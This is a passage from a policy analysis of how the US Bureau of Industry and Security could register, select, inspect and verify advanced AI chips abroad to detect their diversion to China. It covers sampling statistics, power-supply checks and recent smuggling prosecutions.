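None of these proposals includes a firm cost estimate. The database should be cheap, since records of even several million chips, with a few transfers each, would fit in an ordinary commercial system. Most of the cost would come from resolving discrepancies. If, hypothetically, BIS received 20,000 transfer reports a year and found a discrepancy in 5 per cent of them, it would have 1,000 to resolve. This would occupy two or three analysts if each discrepancy took half a day, or ten if each took two days. *Report evaluating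 an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 election, considered a registry immediately feasible but doubted that BIS could enforce it without more money. That seems more realistic than CNAS's view that the existing budget would be enough.

### Burden, secrecy and false entries

Some critics think the government is giving companies a job it should do itself. Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead of making American firms track chips, because tracking could make foreign buyers doubt that American technology is reliable. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises similar questions about trust and asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions.

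These objections apply more strongly to devices in the chips than to a sales registry. Large sellers probably already hold most of the necessary data, as CNAS points out, and could automate their reports. Small resellers would find reporting harder, especially foreign ones that have never dealt with BIS. More BIS staff would complement a registry but would be a poor substitute for one, because inspectors would still need a list to check against.

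Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern. A full registry would show who was buying how many chips and where they were building, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. The law already restricts what BIS can publish about licences, and Congress could extend the same protection to registry entries. This would not prevent a break-in, but BIS could reduce the damage from one by giving each analyst access only to the entries they need and by leaving out prices. Some countries also restrict the transfer of data abroad, and Huizenga would have the Commerce Department adapt its rules to those laws.

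The hardest objection is that smugglers would lie. In the Malaysian case, the shell company could have filed a truthful report while the chips were in the rented data centre and then not reported when they left. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a submission to BIS from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes standards that would require more direct verification over time, including security features on the chips that confirm their location and use.

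A registry can still help before such features exist. The seller and buyer of a server can each report the sale, and BIS can compare their reports. BIS can also look for a serial number that appears in two places, or a repair request from a country other than the one on record. A company that files a false entry has also made a specific claim that an inspector can check. These checks would catch careless smugglers more often than careful ones, and they would work only if BIS had the systems and staff time to run them.

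### BIS's data systems

BIS does its licensing work in the Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System (CUESS), which is unclassified. Exporters submit applications through a public website called SNAP-R. When other agencies need to review an application, CUESS sends it to USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system.

BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign companies in a third place, a classified SharePoint site. GAO found that only a limited number of Defense and Energy staff could access the site. BIS did not copy the reports into USXPORTS, so Energy officials did not always know when a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute procedure, in which BIS would show them more information.

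A warning about a chip buyer could stay in one system while an analyst approves or records that buyer's purchases in another. An unclassified registry would have the same problem unless BIS could at least flag the entries for which cleared staff should check the classified file.

The government has already tried to put licensing on one system. HigherGov's *BIS Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System (CUESS)* lists giving licensing officers all licensing information in one place as a benefit of CUESS. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the move to a single system across agencies had failed. BIS and its Defense Department counterpart had disagreed about data formats, managed change requests poorly and put too few resources into the work. A registry that took data from dozens of companies would face the same difficulties.

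According to GAO, BIS had made small improvements to its licensing database by mid-2025 and had requested $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin a broader modernisation. *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), which contained that request, also proposed cutting contract support for computing and telecommunications. Dorsey (2025) wrote in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* that the 2025 plans included tools to alert analysts automatically to suspicious export patterns. Congress then held the bureau's total budget flat.

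There has been little public sign of a major replacement since. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, still called the modernisation of BIS's systems "long-overdue". In July, Kessler described the 2027 budget request to Congress as money for agents, engineers and tariff work, and did not mention new data systems.

Congress has proposals to pay for them. H.R. 4920, a House bill summarised by Congress Docket, would replace BIS's main systems with a single one and authorise $25 million a year from 2026 to 2029. The $100 million total matches BIS officials' estimate, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In June 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a proposed amendment with similar aims, including the use of commercial trade data and tools for mapping supply chains.

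According to ExecutiveGov, CSIS recommended cross-checking AES filings in real time against BIS's own records, classified intelligence and public sources. This would be a more modest improvement, but one of the most useful. For AI chips, it could show within days that a company had received more servers than its licence allowed.

### A minimum record for one chip

BIS could monitor a chip with limited information about it. The following record, for one of the eight chips in the invented server, contains roughly the minimum an inspector or auditor would need.

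| Field | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model and serial number | H200, serial ending 4471 | Chip designer |
| Server serial number and position | Server ending 0928, position 3 of 8 | Server builder |
| Previous holders, with dates | Builder, January 2027; Irish reseller, February 2027 | Each seller |
| Current owner and headquarters of its ultimate parent | Portuguese company, Portuguese parent | Buyer and company registers |
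| Legal basis for the last transfer | No licence required | Seller |
| Site and operator | Street address, hall 2, rack 14; run by the owner | Operator |
| Declared use and main remote customers | Rented computing; three named companies | Operator |
| Last confirmation | 12 May 2027, serial number seen by a BIS officer | BIS |
| Status | In service | Owner |

Each entry should also show who supplied it and when. A reseller's statement in February that a chip is in Portugal and an officer's sighting of it there in May are different kinds of evidence, and a database that stores only "Portugal" can't distinguish them. BIS should keep old entries when it adds new ones, so that an auditor can reconstruct what BIS knew on a given day. If the owner replaces a chip, the old chip's record should stay open until someone accounts for that chip, and the new one should get its own record linked to the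 same server.

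## Choosing which data centres to check

BIS has so few overseas officers that it would have to leave most sites unvisited in any year, even with a complete record of chips. Export compliance specialists choose where the officers go. They work in the International Operations Division of the Office of Enforcement Analysis, the part of Export Enforcement that works from records. According to BIS, the division evaluates the people and companies that receive controlled goods in order to pick targets for checks.

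### How the analysts choose now

The specialists search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. BIS issues priorities for this work each year, and a supervisor approves the choices.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS chose its checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 for goods that might end up in Russia or Belarus. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the checks. Most did not know about the annual priorities or did not use them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None made a risk assessment or kept the analysis behind their choices. An audit in 2020 had found similar problems, and BIS had responded with guides that mostly explained how to enter data.

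BIS's old case system cannot suggest targets, so specialists have searched for them by hand in millions of lines of shipping data. A senior BIS official likened the task to "finding a needle in a haystack".

AI chips pose a further difficulty because BIS selects shipments to check rather than data centres. A specialist who looks back only 12 months will miss a server that arrived three years ago, though its owner may be more likely to resell it at that age. Large sites also appear in the data more often, so one that received 40 deliveries appears 40 times as often as a small site that received one. Grouping the deliveries by site first and then choosing among the sites would make more sense.

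Selecting a site for a check is only useful if an officer then visits it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had opened for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and BIS managers learned this from the auditors. The case system sends no reminders, so a supervisor has to open each record to see whether the check is overdue.

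### The red flags of May 2025

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published in May 2025, lists 11 red flags for sales of advanced AI chips. The list is meant for exporters to use before a sale, but an analyst can also use most of the flags afterwards to rank sites. The right-hand column of the table gives an assessment of how much a desk search would reveal.

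| Red flag | Can an analyst test it from a desk? |
|---|---|
| 1. The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Yes, in export filings, for goods that left from the United States |
| 2. The customer received some before then and far more since | Yes, with the same gap |
| 3. The only address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use | Yes, with maps and property records |
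| 4. The company has little presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language | Yes, if the analyst reads the language |
| 5. The installation address or the headquarters of the ultimate parent is unknown | Partly, through company registers |
| 6. The recipient is in a business that has no use for many chips, such as freight forwarding | Yes |
| 7. The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list | Yes, by matching addresses |
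| 8. The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Yes, usually |
| 9. The buyer is in a country where the chips need a licence | Yes, at once |
| 10. The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Partly, as worked out below |
| 11. A company that rents out computing power does not or cannot confirm that its users have no Chinese headquarters | Hardly; the exporter's file shows only what the company said |

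The flags that are easy to test are also easy to avoid. The shell company in the Malaysian smuggling case had a website, an email address and space in a real data centre. It would probably have raised the first flag, because its backers set it up to smuggle chips, but any honest start-up would raise that flag too.

An analyst should also be careful about adding flags together. A company formed last month will have no chip purchases before 2022 and may not have much of a website yet, but both flags arise because the company is new. Two flags from unrelated sources, such as a hidden Chinese shareholder and a power supply too small for the order, deserve much more weight.

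The guidance also asks exporters to check when a new customer was incorporated and to get written confirmation from the data centre that it can run the servers. It recommends that suppliers visit the site or send an independent auditor. BIS can demand records of these checks from the exporter, and a missing record is relevant to choosing which data centres to check.

### Comparing the chips with the power supply

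The tenth flag can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose a buyer declares 4,000 Nvidia H200 chips at one site. Nvidia's DGX H200 server holds eight of these chips and has a published maximum power draw of about 10.2 kilowatts.

- **Servers:** 4,000 ÷ 8 = 500.
- **Power for the servers:** 500 × 10.2 kilowatts = 5.1 megawatts.
- **Power for the site:** about 6.6 megawatts, if cooling and other losses add 30 per cent.

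If the local grid company's records show a 3-megawatt connection, the site can run about 226 of these servers at full load, or roughly 1,800 chips. Servers seldom draw their maximum all the time, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with a lower figure. At 70 per cent of the maximum, the site could run about 2,600 chips, which still leaves 1,400 unexplained. The owner may be storing them until the site gets a bigger connection, but they may also have been diverted to China, which is a good reason to send an inspector.

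Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A site with plenty of power may need it for other customers' machines, and the data centre in the Malaysian case could presumably have run the chips that passed through it.

BIS's guidance tells exporters to look harder at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, or about 7,800 H200s at Nvidia's power rating. The November 2026 rule on remote access has a much lower threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the operator needs a licence once it supplies customers from China and the other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 750 H200s, drawing roughly 1 megawatt, would reach that threshold. An analyst who used the 10-megawatt threshold to choose sites would miss many that could break the newer rule.

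The same rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as though they were one. BIS should therefore list linked sites together. Otherwise, an operator could avoid notice by spreading its servers over several buildings.

### Satellite images and public records

A data centre with thousands of AI servers needs a high-capacity grid connection, rows of cooling units and usually backup generators. Most of this equipment stands outdoors or on the roof, where commercial satellites can photograph it. An analyst can compare images taken a few months apart to see whether anyone has built a 20-megawatt site that a buyer described. Planning documents and generator permits often give the capacity.

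Images cannot show which chips are inside a data centre or who rents them. They also do little to help find a few racks in a large shared building, where smuggled chips are more likely to be hidden than on a new campus.

Company registers can show a firm's founding date, directors and shareholders, though some countries keep owners' names private and a nominee can stand in for the real owner anywhere. Customs records from the country where the chips landed may reveal more. For example, Malaysian records may show a shipment of servers from Malaysia to Hong Kong that does not appear in American export filings. BIS could get these records from the Malaysian government. For some countries, it could also buy customs records from a data company.

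### Tips and rewards for whistleblowers

A warehouse worker who repacks servers for China has information that an analyst cannot get through desk research. Outsiders have already found violations that BIS missed. The research firm TechInsights found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made a chip for Huawei. TechInsights contacted TSMC, which then reported the matter to the US government. By then, according to Lawfare, millions of the chips had gone to China.

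The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would protect whistleblowers and pay them for such information. Someone who voluntarily gave BIS original information that led to a qualifying penalty would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The bill is modelled on the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, credits that programme with helping to produce over $6 billion in penalties in a decade and expects the BIS version to pay for itself.

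The rewards could be very large. Peters (2026), the Assistant Secretary who heads Export Enforcement, told Congress that the maximum financial penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For an order like the $120 million one in the Malaysian case, the maximum would be $240 million and the reward $24 million to $72 million. But the reward is at most 30 per cent of what BIS collects, and a shell company has little to collect. The scheme should therefore work best on employees of companies with American assets, such as server builders and large distributors, and it offers much less to someone who works for the smuggler.

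Rewards would also attract weak and malicious tips, some of them from competitors. BIS would need people to sort them, and its investigators already have more leads than they can follow up.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), and the Senate's bill was pending in the House in June. The annual defence bill released on 8 December contains three chip measures, including new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) does not list whistleblower rewards among the measures.

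### Random visits and risk scores

Suppose that 400 foreign sites hold controlled AI chips and that BIS can visit 40 a year. If it draws the 40 at random, each site has a 90 per cent chance of going unvisited that year. With a new draw each year, the chance of going unvisited for three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, which a smuggler might well accept.

Suppose that 20 of the 400 sites are diverting chips and that a visit always reveals it. BIS gives every site a risk score and visits only those it flags, choosing among them at random if there are more than 40. The accuracy figures in the table are invented, since nobody has published any for BIS.

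| Method | Sites flagged | Diverting sites among them | Diverting sites found in 40 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | none | none | 2 |
| Weaker score: flags 50% of diverting sites and 20% of honest ones | 86 | 10 | about 5 |
| Better score: flags 80% of diverting sites and 10% of honest ones | 54 | 16 | about 12 |

Even a mediocre score more than doubles the number of discoveries. This is a strong argument for using most visits on suspicious sites.

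The better score still misses four diverting sites, and if BIS visits only flagged sites, it won't find those four until the score changes. BIS could use 10 of its 40 yearly visits to check sites chosen at random from the 346 without a flag. In the first year, it would then find about nine diverting sites instead of twelve, and the ten random visits would usually find none. This shortfall should shrink later, because 40 visits a year would cover all 54 flagged sites in about 16 months.

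BIS should still visit some unflagged sites at random, because otherwise it cannot learn how much diversion its score misses. If inspectors made 30 such visits over three years and found no diversion, more than a tenth of unflagged sites would be unlikely to be diverting chips. That limit is loose, but BIS has nothing better now. Random visits are also harder to prepare for than visits prompted by red flags, which smugglers can read on BIS's website and take steps to avoid.

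The lack of a random comparison weakens BIS's main defence of its current methods. BIS told the auditors that almost 20 per cent of its checks relating to Russia and Belarus had gone badly for the company, and said this showed the checks were effective. Of 676 checks, 38 had an unfavourable result, and in another 94 the officer could not verify the company or the goods. The checks did find problems, but the specialists' choices added nothing if random checks of similar shipments would have gone badly just as often.

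To keep officers from steering the selection, a computer should draw the sites at random, and BIS should record any site that an officer skips and the reason. Every site should go back into the draw each year, because an operator that knows it won't be checked again may become less careful. It would also make sense to give sites with more chips a higher chance of selection, since a diversion there could do more harm. The draw can include only sites that BIS knows about, so BIS needs a good list.

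The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out a suitable number of checks for high-risk shipments. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. The Office replied that BIS already sets itself annual targets and that Congress had just paid for more officers. BIS is right that quotas can spoil inspections, but the number need not be arbitrary. In the example of 400 sites, BIS would need about 83 visits a year to cut the three-year chance of escape from 73 to 50 per cent through random visits alone. Congress could then decide whether those visits were worth the money.

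### Automated screening

BIS does not yet have an automated way of choosing checks. In March 2026 it told the auditors that work on automated analytical tools was under way, "pending available funding", but gave no date. It declined to study the cost of replacing manual methods because it considered such a study redundant. In February 2026 Peters had listed advanced analytics among Export Enforcement's priorities, along with more staff and training.

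H.R. 4920, the bill to replace BIS's computer systems, also calls for tools that combine data sources and trace supply chains, according to Congress Docket. Staff would have to follow up on the results. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports that BIS has asked for 57 more positions for 2027 to generate leads and prosecute cases.

The first useful tools could be simple. Software could flag a customer whose orders tripled in a quarter, match addresses against the restricted lists, and run the power calculation for every declared site. None of this needs machine learning, and an analyst could see why the software had flagged a site. A more complex model would need many past cases to learn from, and BIS's old records are a poor source. In the Russia and Belarus audit, 111 of the 157 checks reviewed lacked supporting documents in the case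 system.

### Errors to expect

With the better score in the example, 38 of the 54 flagged sites are run honestly. That is tolerable if a flag leads only to a visit, which takes about a day of the company's time. Refusing a licence or adding a company to the Unverified List because of a flag alone would be unfair, and would probably damage BIS's relations with other governments.

The data also depend heavily on exporters, who lose sales when they find problems. An exporter that asks its customers no questions has no red flags to report, so a score that counts reported red flags would rank those customers as the safest. BIS's guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind" like this, but Lawfare notes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of knowledge. The simplest remedy is to count a missing answer as a risk. BIS could also use some of its random visits to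 check the US-headquartered companies in the five high-risk countries, because those companies' exemption from licensing depends on exporters' reports.

Bias towards particular countries is harder to notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts Malaysia among its five high-risk countries, so it makes sense to look there first. But suppose 5 per cent of sites in each of Malaysia and Portugal are diverting chips, and BIS visits 100 sites in Malaysia and 20 in Portugal. It will find about five diverting sites in Malaysia and one in Portugal. Anyone who compares these totals instead of the rates will conclude that Malaysia is five times as bad and send even more officers there.

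Comparing the share of visits that find diversion would correct this, provided that BIS chose sites in the same way in both countries. The licence requirement also biases the evidence, because BIS receives applications about Malaysian buyers but not about most Portuguese ones. Smugglers have an incentive to move to countries where BIS knows less, so the random draw should include sites in all such countries.

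## Inspecting a data centre abroad

Once a specialist has chosen a shipment to check, an officer has to inspect it in person. BIS has a general procedure for these visits, which also covers machine tools and aircraft parts. It has not published one specific to AI data centres, where the officer may face thousands of identical machines.

### The documented procedure

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit of Russia and Belarus checks gives the fullest public account of the procedure. The specialist tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. An export control officer, another agent or a Sentinel team then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. A company with something to hide therefore usually has time to prepare.

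Before the visit, the specialist tries to get papers from the exporter:

- the licence, if there is one, with all its conditions
- the export declaration
- shipping papers, such as the air waybill, purchase order or invoice
- a description of the goods, with technical details and pictures if possible

BIS does not require specialists to obtain these documents. An officer who arrives without them may not know how many servers to expect or which users the licence prohibits.

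At the site, the officer collects evidence, such as photographs, and afterwards writes a trip report. The basic method has changed little since January 2004, when GAO described staff visiting foreign companies to verify the use and location of an item. The BIS manual for these checks dates from June 2011, more than eleven years before the first broad chip controls. The auditors consulted it for their June 2026 report on China.

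### The Super Micro case

A criminal case in New York shows how such a visit can go wrong. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be their final user. It allegedly had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

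Prosecutors say the conspirators set out thousands of non-working copies of servers in warehouses to deceive inspectors, because the real ones had already gone to China. Super Micro's auditors saw copies in August 2025. Some of the same copies, with altered labels and serial-number stickers, were allegedly there when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the purchases. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the staging for that visit to December 2025. The Justice Department calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say what the officer concluded.

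One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He is awaiting trial, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still at large.

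On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant and alleged that the group had acted partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). The department describes Shao as a fugitive, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with the three people charged in March.

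If the allegations are true, a sticker with the right serial number is very weak evidence that a server is real. An exporter's audit is no better evidence if the auditors only look at the boxes. The storage should also have raised questions. An AI server earns nothing in a warehouse and loses value as newer chips come out, so a company that keeps large numbers of them in boxes should have a good explanation.

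### Checking a hall of AI servers

Researchers outside government have proposed a more demanding inspection for AI chips, in which an officer picks serial numbers at random and tests the chips with those numbers. BIS has published nothing showing that its officers do this. The rest of the inspection described here is also a suggestion, and uses the invented site with 4,000 Nvidia H200 chips in 500 servers.

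The officer should start by counting the racks. At four servers to a rack, the site needs 125 racks, which two people with a floor plan can count in an hour or so. The officer can then check the count against the electricity meter. The servers would draw 5.1 megawatts at full load and about 3.6 megawatts at 70 per cent load, so a reading of 1 megawatt would mean that most of them were idle or absent. Several months of electricity bills are better evidence than a single reading, because an operator cannot change past power use in the week before a visit.

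The officer should next compare the serial numbers with a list from the manufacturer or exporter, because a list from the operator would leave out anything the operator wanted to hide. The officer can start with the label on the case, but should also read the serial numbers electronically. Most AI servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that reports which parts are inside, and Nvidia's chips also report their own serial numbers to standard software. A dishonest operator could make a screen show any number, so the officer should connect a BIS laptop or restart the server with BIS's own software. Recent Nvidia data centre chips can also sign a random number with a secret key. Software can check this signature, which a replica without the chip could not produce, against Nvidia's certificates.

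The officer then needs to see the servers work. A short calculation with a known running time on an H200 would expose an empty case, and probably an older chip under a new label. Power use should jump while it runs. If some servers are in storage, the officer should choose which ones staff unbox and plug in. Operators will object, with some reason, to stopping a paying customer's job. On busy servers, the officer can read the management controller without interrupting the job, and keep the full test for servers that are free or due for maintenance. Neither check requires access to customers' data.

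Interviews can reveal things that inspecting the machines cannot. The officer should speak separately to the site manager, a technician and someone who handles customer accounts. The officer can ask the technician what happened to the last chip that failed. A site that has run thousands of chips for a year will have had failures, and it should have a repair record that matches the answer. The accounts person can show who pays for the computing power, although the customer named on an invoice may not be the real user.

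### How many chips to test

Testing all 4,000 chips would take weeks, but a random sample can reveal a large loss quickly. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, a chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* randomly picked chips are all present is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have 95 per cent confidence of finding at least one missing chip, the officer needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent. Solving for *n* gives:

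n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − share missing)

With 5 per cent missing, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4, so the officer has to test 59 chips.

| Share of chips missing | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The formula treats the site as very large. At a small site a smaller sample is enough, because each chip tested is a noticeable share of the total. If 4 chips out of 400 are missing, the officer needs to test 211 chips, not 299.

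A clean sample of 59 does not prove that every chip is there. If 1 per cent of the chips at this site (40 chips) were missing, the sample would still come up clean about 55 per cent of the time. At a site with 100,000 chips, even 5 per cent missing would be 5,000 chips, enough for a substantial cluster in China. To have the same confidence of noticing 200 missing chips there, the officer would need to test about 1,500.

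The calculation rests on assumptions that a smuggler would try to break:

- **The inspector picks the sample.** If the operator chooses the racks, 59 good chips show only that the operator has 59 good chips. The officer should draw the numbers from BIS's list after arriving, so that nobody can prepare the right servers.
- **Nobody can bring chips in afterwards.** An operator who learns the numbers in the morning might fetch the missing servers from another site by evening. The officer should reveal a few numbers at a time and test those servers at once. Colleagues should visit any nearby site with the same owner on the same day.
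- **Each pick is independent.** Smugglers are likely to take whole servers. Testing all eight chips in each of eight servers gives 64 results but only eight real chances to find a gap. If 5 per cent of the servers were gone, that method would notice only 34 per cent of the time. The officer should test one chip in each of 59 servers.
- **The test recognises a fake.** If it catches only half of them, the sample for 5 per cent has to double to about 119. If it catches none, no sample is large enough. An officer who read 299 stickers on well-labelled replicas would find nothing wrong.

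The list also has to be up to date, or chips that technicians have replaced will look like missing ones.

### People, tools and return visits

If each chip takes ten minutes, a sample of 59 takes one person about ten hours and a sample of 299 about fifty. BIS's overseas officers average nearly three checks a week, but the larger sample alone would take one officer more than a working week. Reading serial numbers through the site's management network would be much faster, but the officer would have to trust the operator's system more.

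An inspection team of at least two people seems sensible, with an officer who knows the export rules and how to question witnesses, and a technician who has worked with AI servers, because few people are good at both jobs. They also need someone who reads the local language well enough to follow an invoice or a lease, and that person should work for BIS, not the site. The team needs only a laptop with test software, a power meter, a camera and numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. Seals would save time on a return visit, because the team could test fewer of the servers whose seals were intact.

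Return visits matter because chips can be moved as soon as an inspection ends. A second visit a few months later, with a new sample and only a day or two of notice, could catch smugglers who keep chips on site just long enough to pass the first, as those in the Malaysian case allegedly planned to do. BIS should also inspect soon after delivery, because if it first visits a site in the third year, the chips could have been gone since the first month.

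### Grading the result

The officer recommends one of three ratings, the specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

| Rating | Meaning | What the specialist should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The item is there and its use follows the rules | Nothing more |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion or another violation | Add the parties to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
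| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the site refused entry or the item could not be found | Add the parties to the watch list and consider them for the Unverified List |

An officer who saw 500 labelled boxes and one who tested 59 running servers could both rate the inspection "favourable". For AI chips, the trip report should therefore state how many chips the team tested, who chose them, what the test was and how the team explained any mismatch, so that an auditor can tell a strong result from a weak one.

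The supervisor also needs to see that evidence. In the Russia and Belarus audit, specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails or shipping papers when they submitted a check for a final rating. For seven checks they could not find any supporting documents, not even the trip report.

Results can also go unused. BIS guidance gives specialists 10 days to submit a favourable result to a supervisor and 5 days to submit any other result. In its June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 76 that had stayed open past those deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 of these cases, the specialist had not put Chinese parties with poor results on the watch list, so any later licence application from them would not have received the extra screening. BIS disputed the auditors' overall verdict on its enforcement in China but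 accepted both recommendations.

### Permission to enter

Inspecting a data centre often requires consent from more than one party. For example, if a company rents a locked cage in a shared building in Kuala Lumpur, the building's owner can let the officer through the front door, but only the tenant can open the cage, and the servers may belong to a leasing company. BIS should find out who holds the keys and passwords before it sends an officer.

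The host government may also want to approve the visit or send someone along. In China, under an understanding reached in 2004, the Ministry of Commerce arranges BIS's visits and ministry officials usually attend. This gives BIS access but lets the ministry control the timing. Access to sites in China matters more now that BIS considers licences for H200-class chips case by case. BIS could require a Chinese buyer to accept inspections as a licence condition, but even if the buyer complied, the visit might not happen because the ministry might not set a date.

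### When a government blocks a check

On 7 October 2022, together with its first broad chip controls, BIS adopted a policy for cases where a foreign government's inaction prevents a check. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, BIS will add the company to the Unverified List if the government's inaction has prevented the check for 60 days after the request. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

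BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List the same day, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. For parties already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said that a long enough delay would put a party on the Entity List (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022)).

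In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed a host government's lack of cooperation as a ground for adding companies to the Unverified List. The 60-day periods are less secure because they come from a policy memorandum, which BIS can change without amending a regulation. The memorandum was still on BIS's website in May 2024, under *Enforcement Policy Memos*, and BIS does not appear to have publicly withdrawn or reaffirmed it since.

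BIS opened 62 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, which is some evidence that the policy helped. But China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during fiscal 2023, and these figures don't show how much of the increase was due to each change.

The Unverified List is a fairly mild sanction. Suppliers can no longer use licence exceptions for a listed company, and where no licence is needed they must get a signed statement from it before shipping. The Entity List is much more damaging, but it comes after four months, which is plenty of time to empty a data centre. BIS could shorten the periods for AI chips, but that would be harsher on honest companies, which can already be listed because of something their government did. When a government will not allow a check, the regulations let BIS protect such companies by accepting another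 method of verifying them.

BIS can also add companies that themselves obstruct a check to the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS's reasons for a group of 32 additions in September 2025 included evasion of end-use checks.

BIS does not use the Unverified List consistently. Of the 94 checks relating to Russia and Belarus that ended as unverified in fiscal 2022 and 2023, only 8 led to a listing. Specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in another 19 checks. One of the parties had not answered the request for a check and had no premises at its supposed Hong Kong location. The officer had recommended listing it, and BIS supervisors blamed staff turnover for the omission.

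### Access agreed in advance

BIS has the most bargaining power before the chips ship. Under its validated end-user programme, it approves a foreign company in advance to receive certain items without a licence for each shipment. One factor in the decision is whether the company agrees to on-site reviews by US officials, according to the *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*. BIS opened the programme to data centres in autumn 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule reorganised it a few months later. The terms may have changed since, so an operator should check the current section 748.15 of the EAR before relying on the programme. BIS keeps some leverage after approval because it can revoke the authorisation. It did this to plants in China in September 2025, but as part of a wider tightening of controls on chipmaking equipment, not because anyone had refused an inspection.

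Agreements between governments could also secure the host country's consent to inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress that it had concluded technology agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that allow investment in advanced US chips under "strong security conditions". It did not say whether those conditions include inspections. A congressional committee could ask how much notice BIS must give, whether it can choose which servers to inspect, and what happens if an operator refuses.

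In July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allowed advanced AI chips to go to the UAE without a licence if the recipient and all the end users have approval. The approved parties are UAE government agencies, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. State-owned corporations do not qualify automatically, and everyone else in the country still needs a licence.

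BIS can still check these chips, because its end-use checks cover unlicensed exports too and it has an export control officer in the UAE. The EAR's restrictions on particular uses and users also still apply. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) points out that exporters must still keep records and screen the parties. But without a licence, BIS has no application describing the intended use and no licence conditions through which to require serial numbers or access. The rule itself sets no inspection terms.

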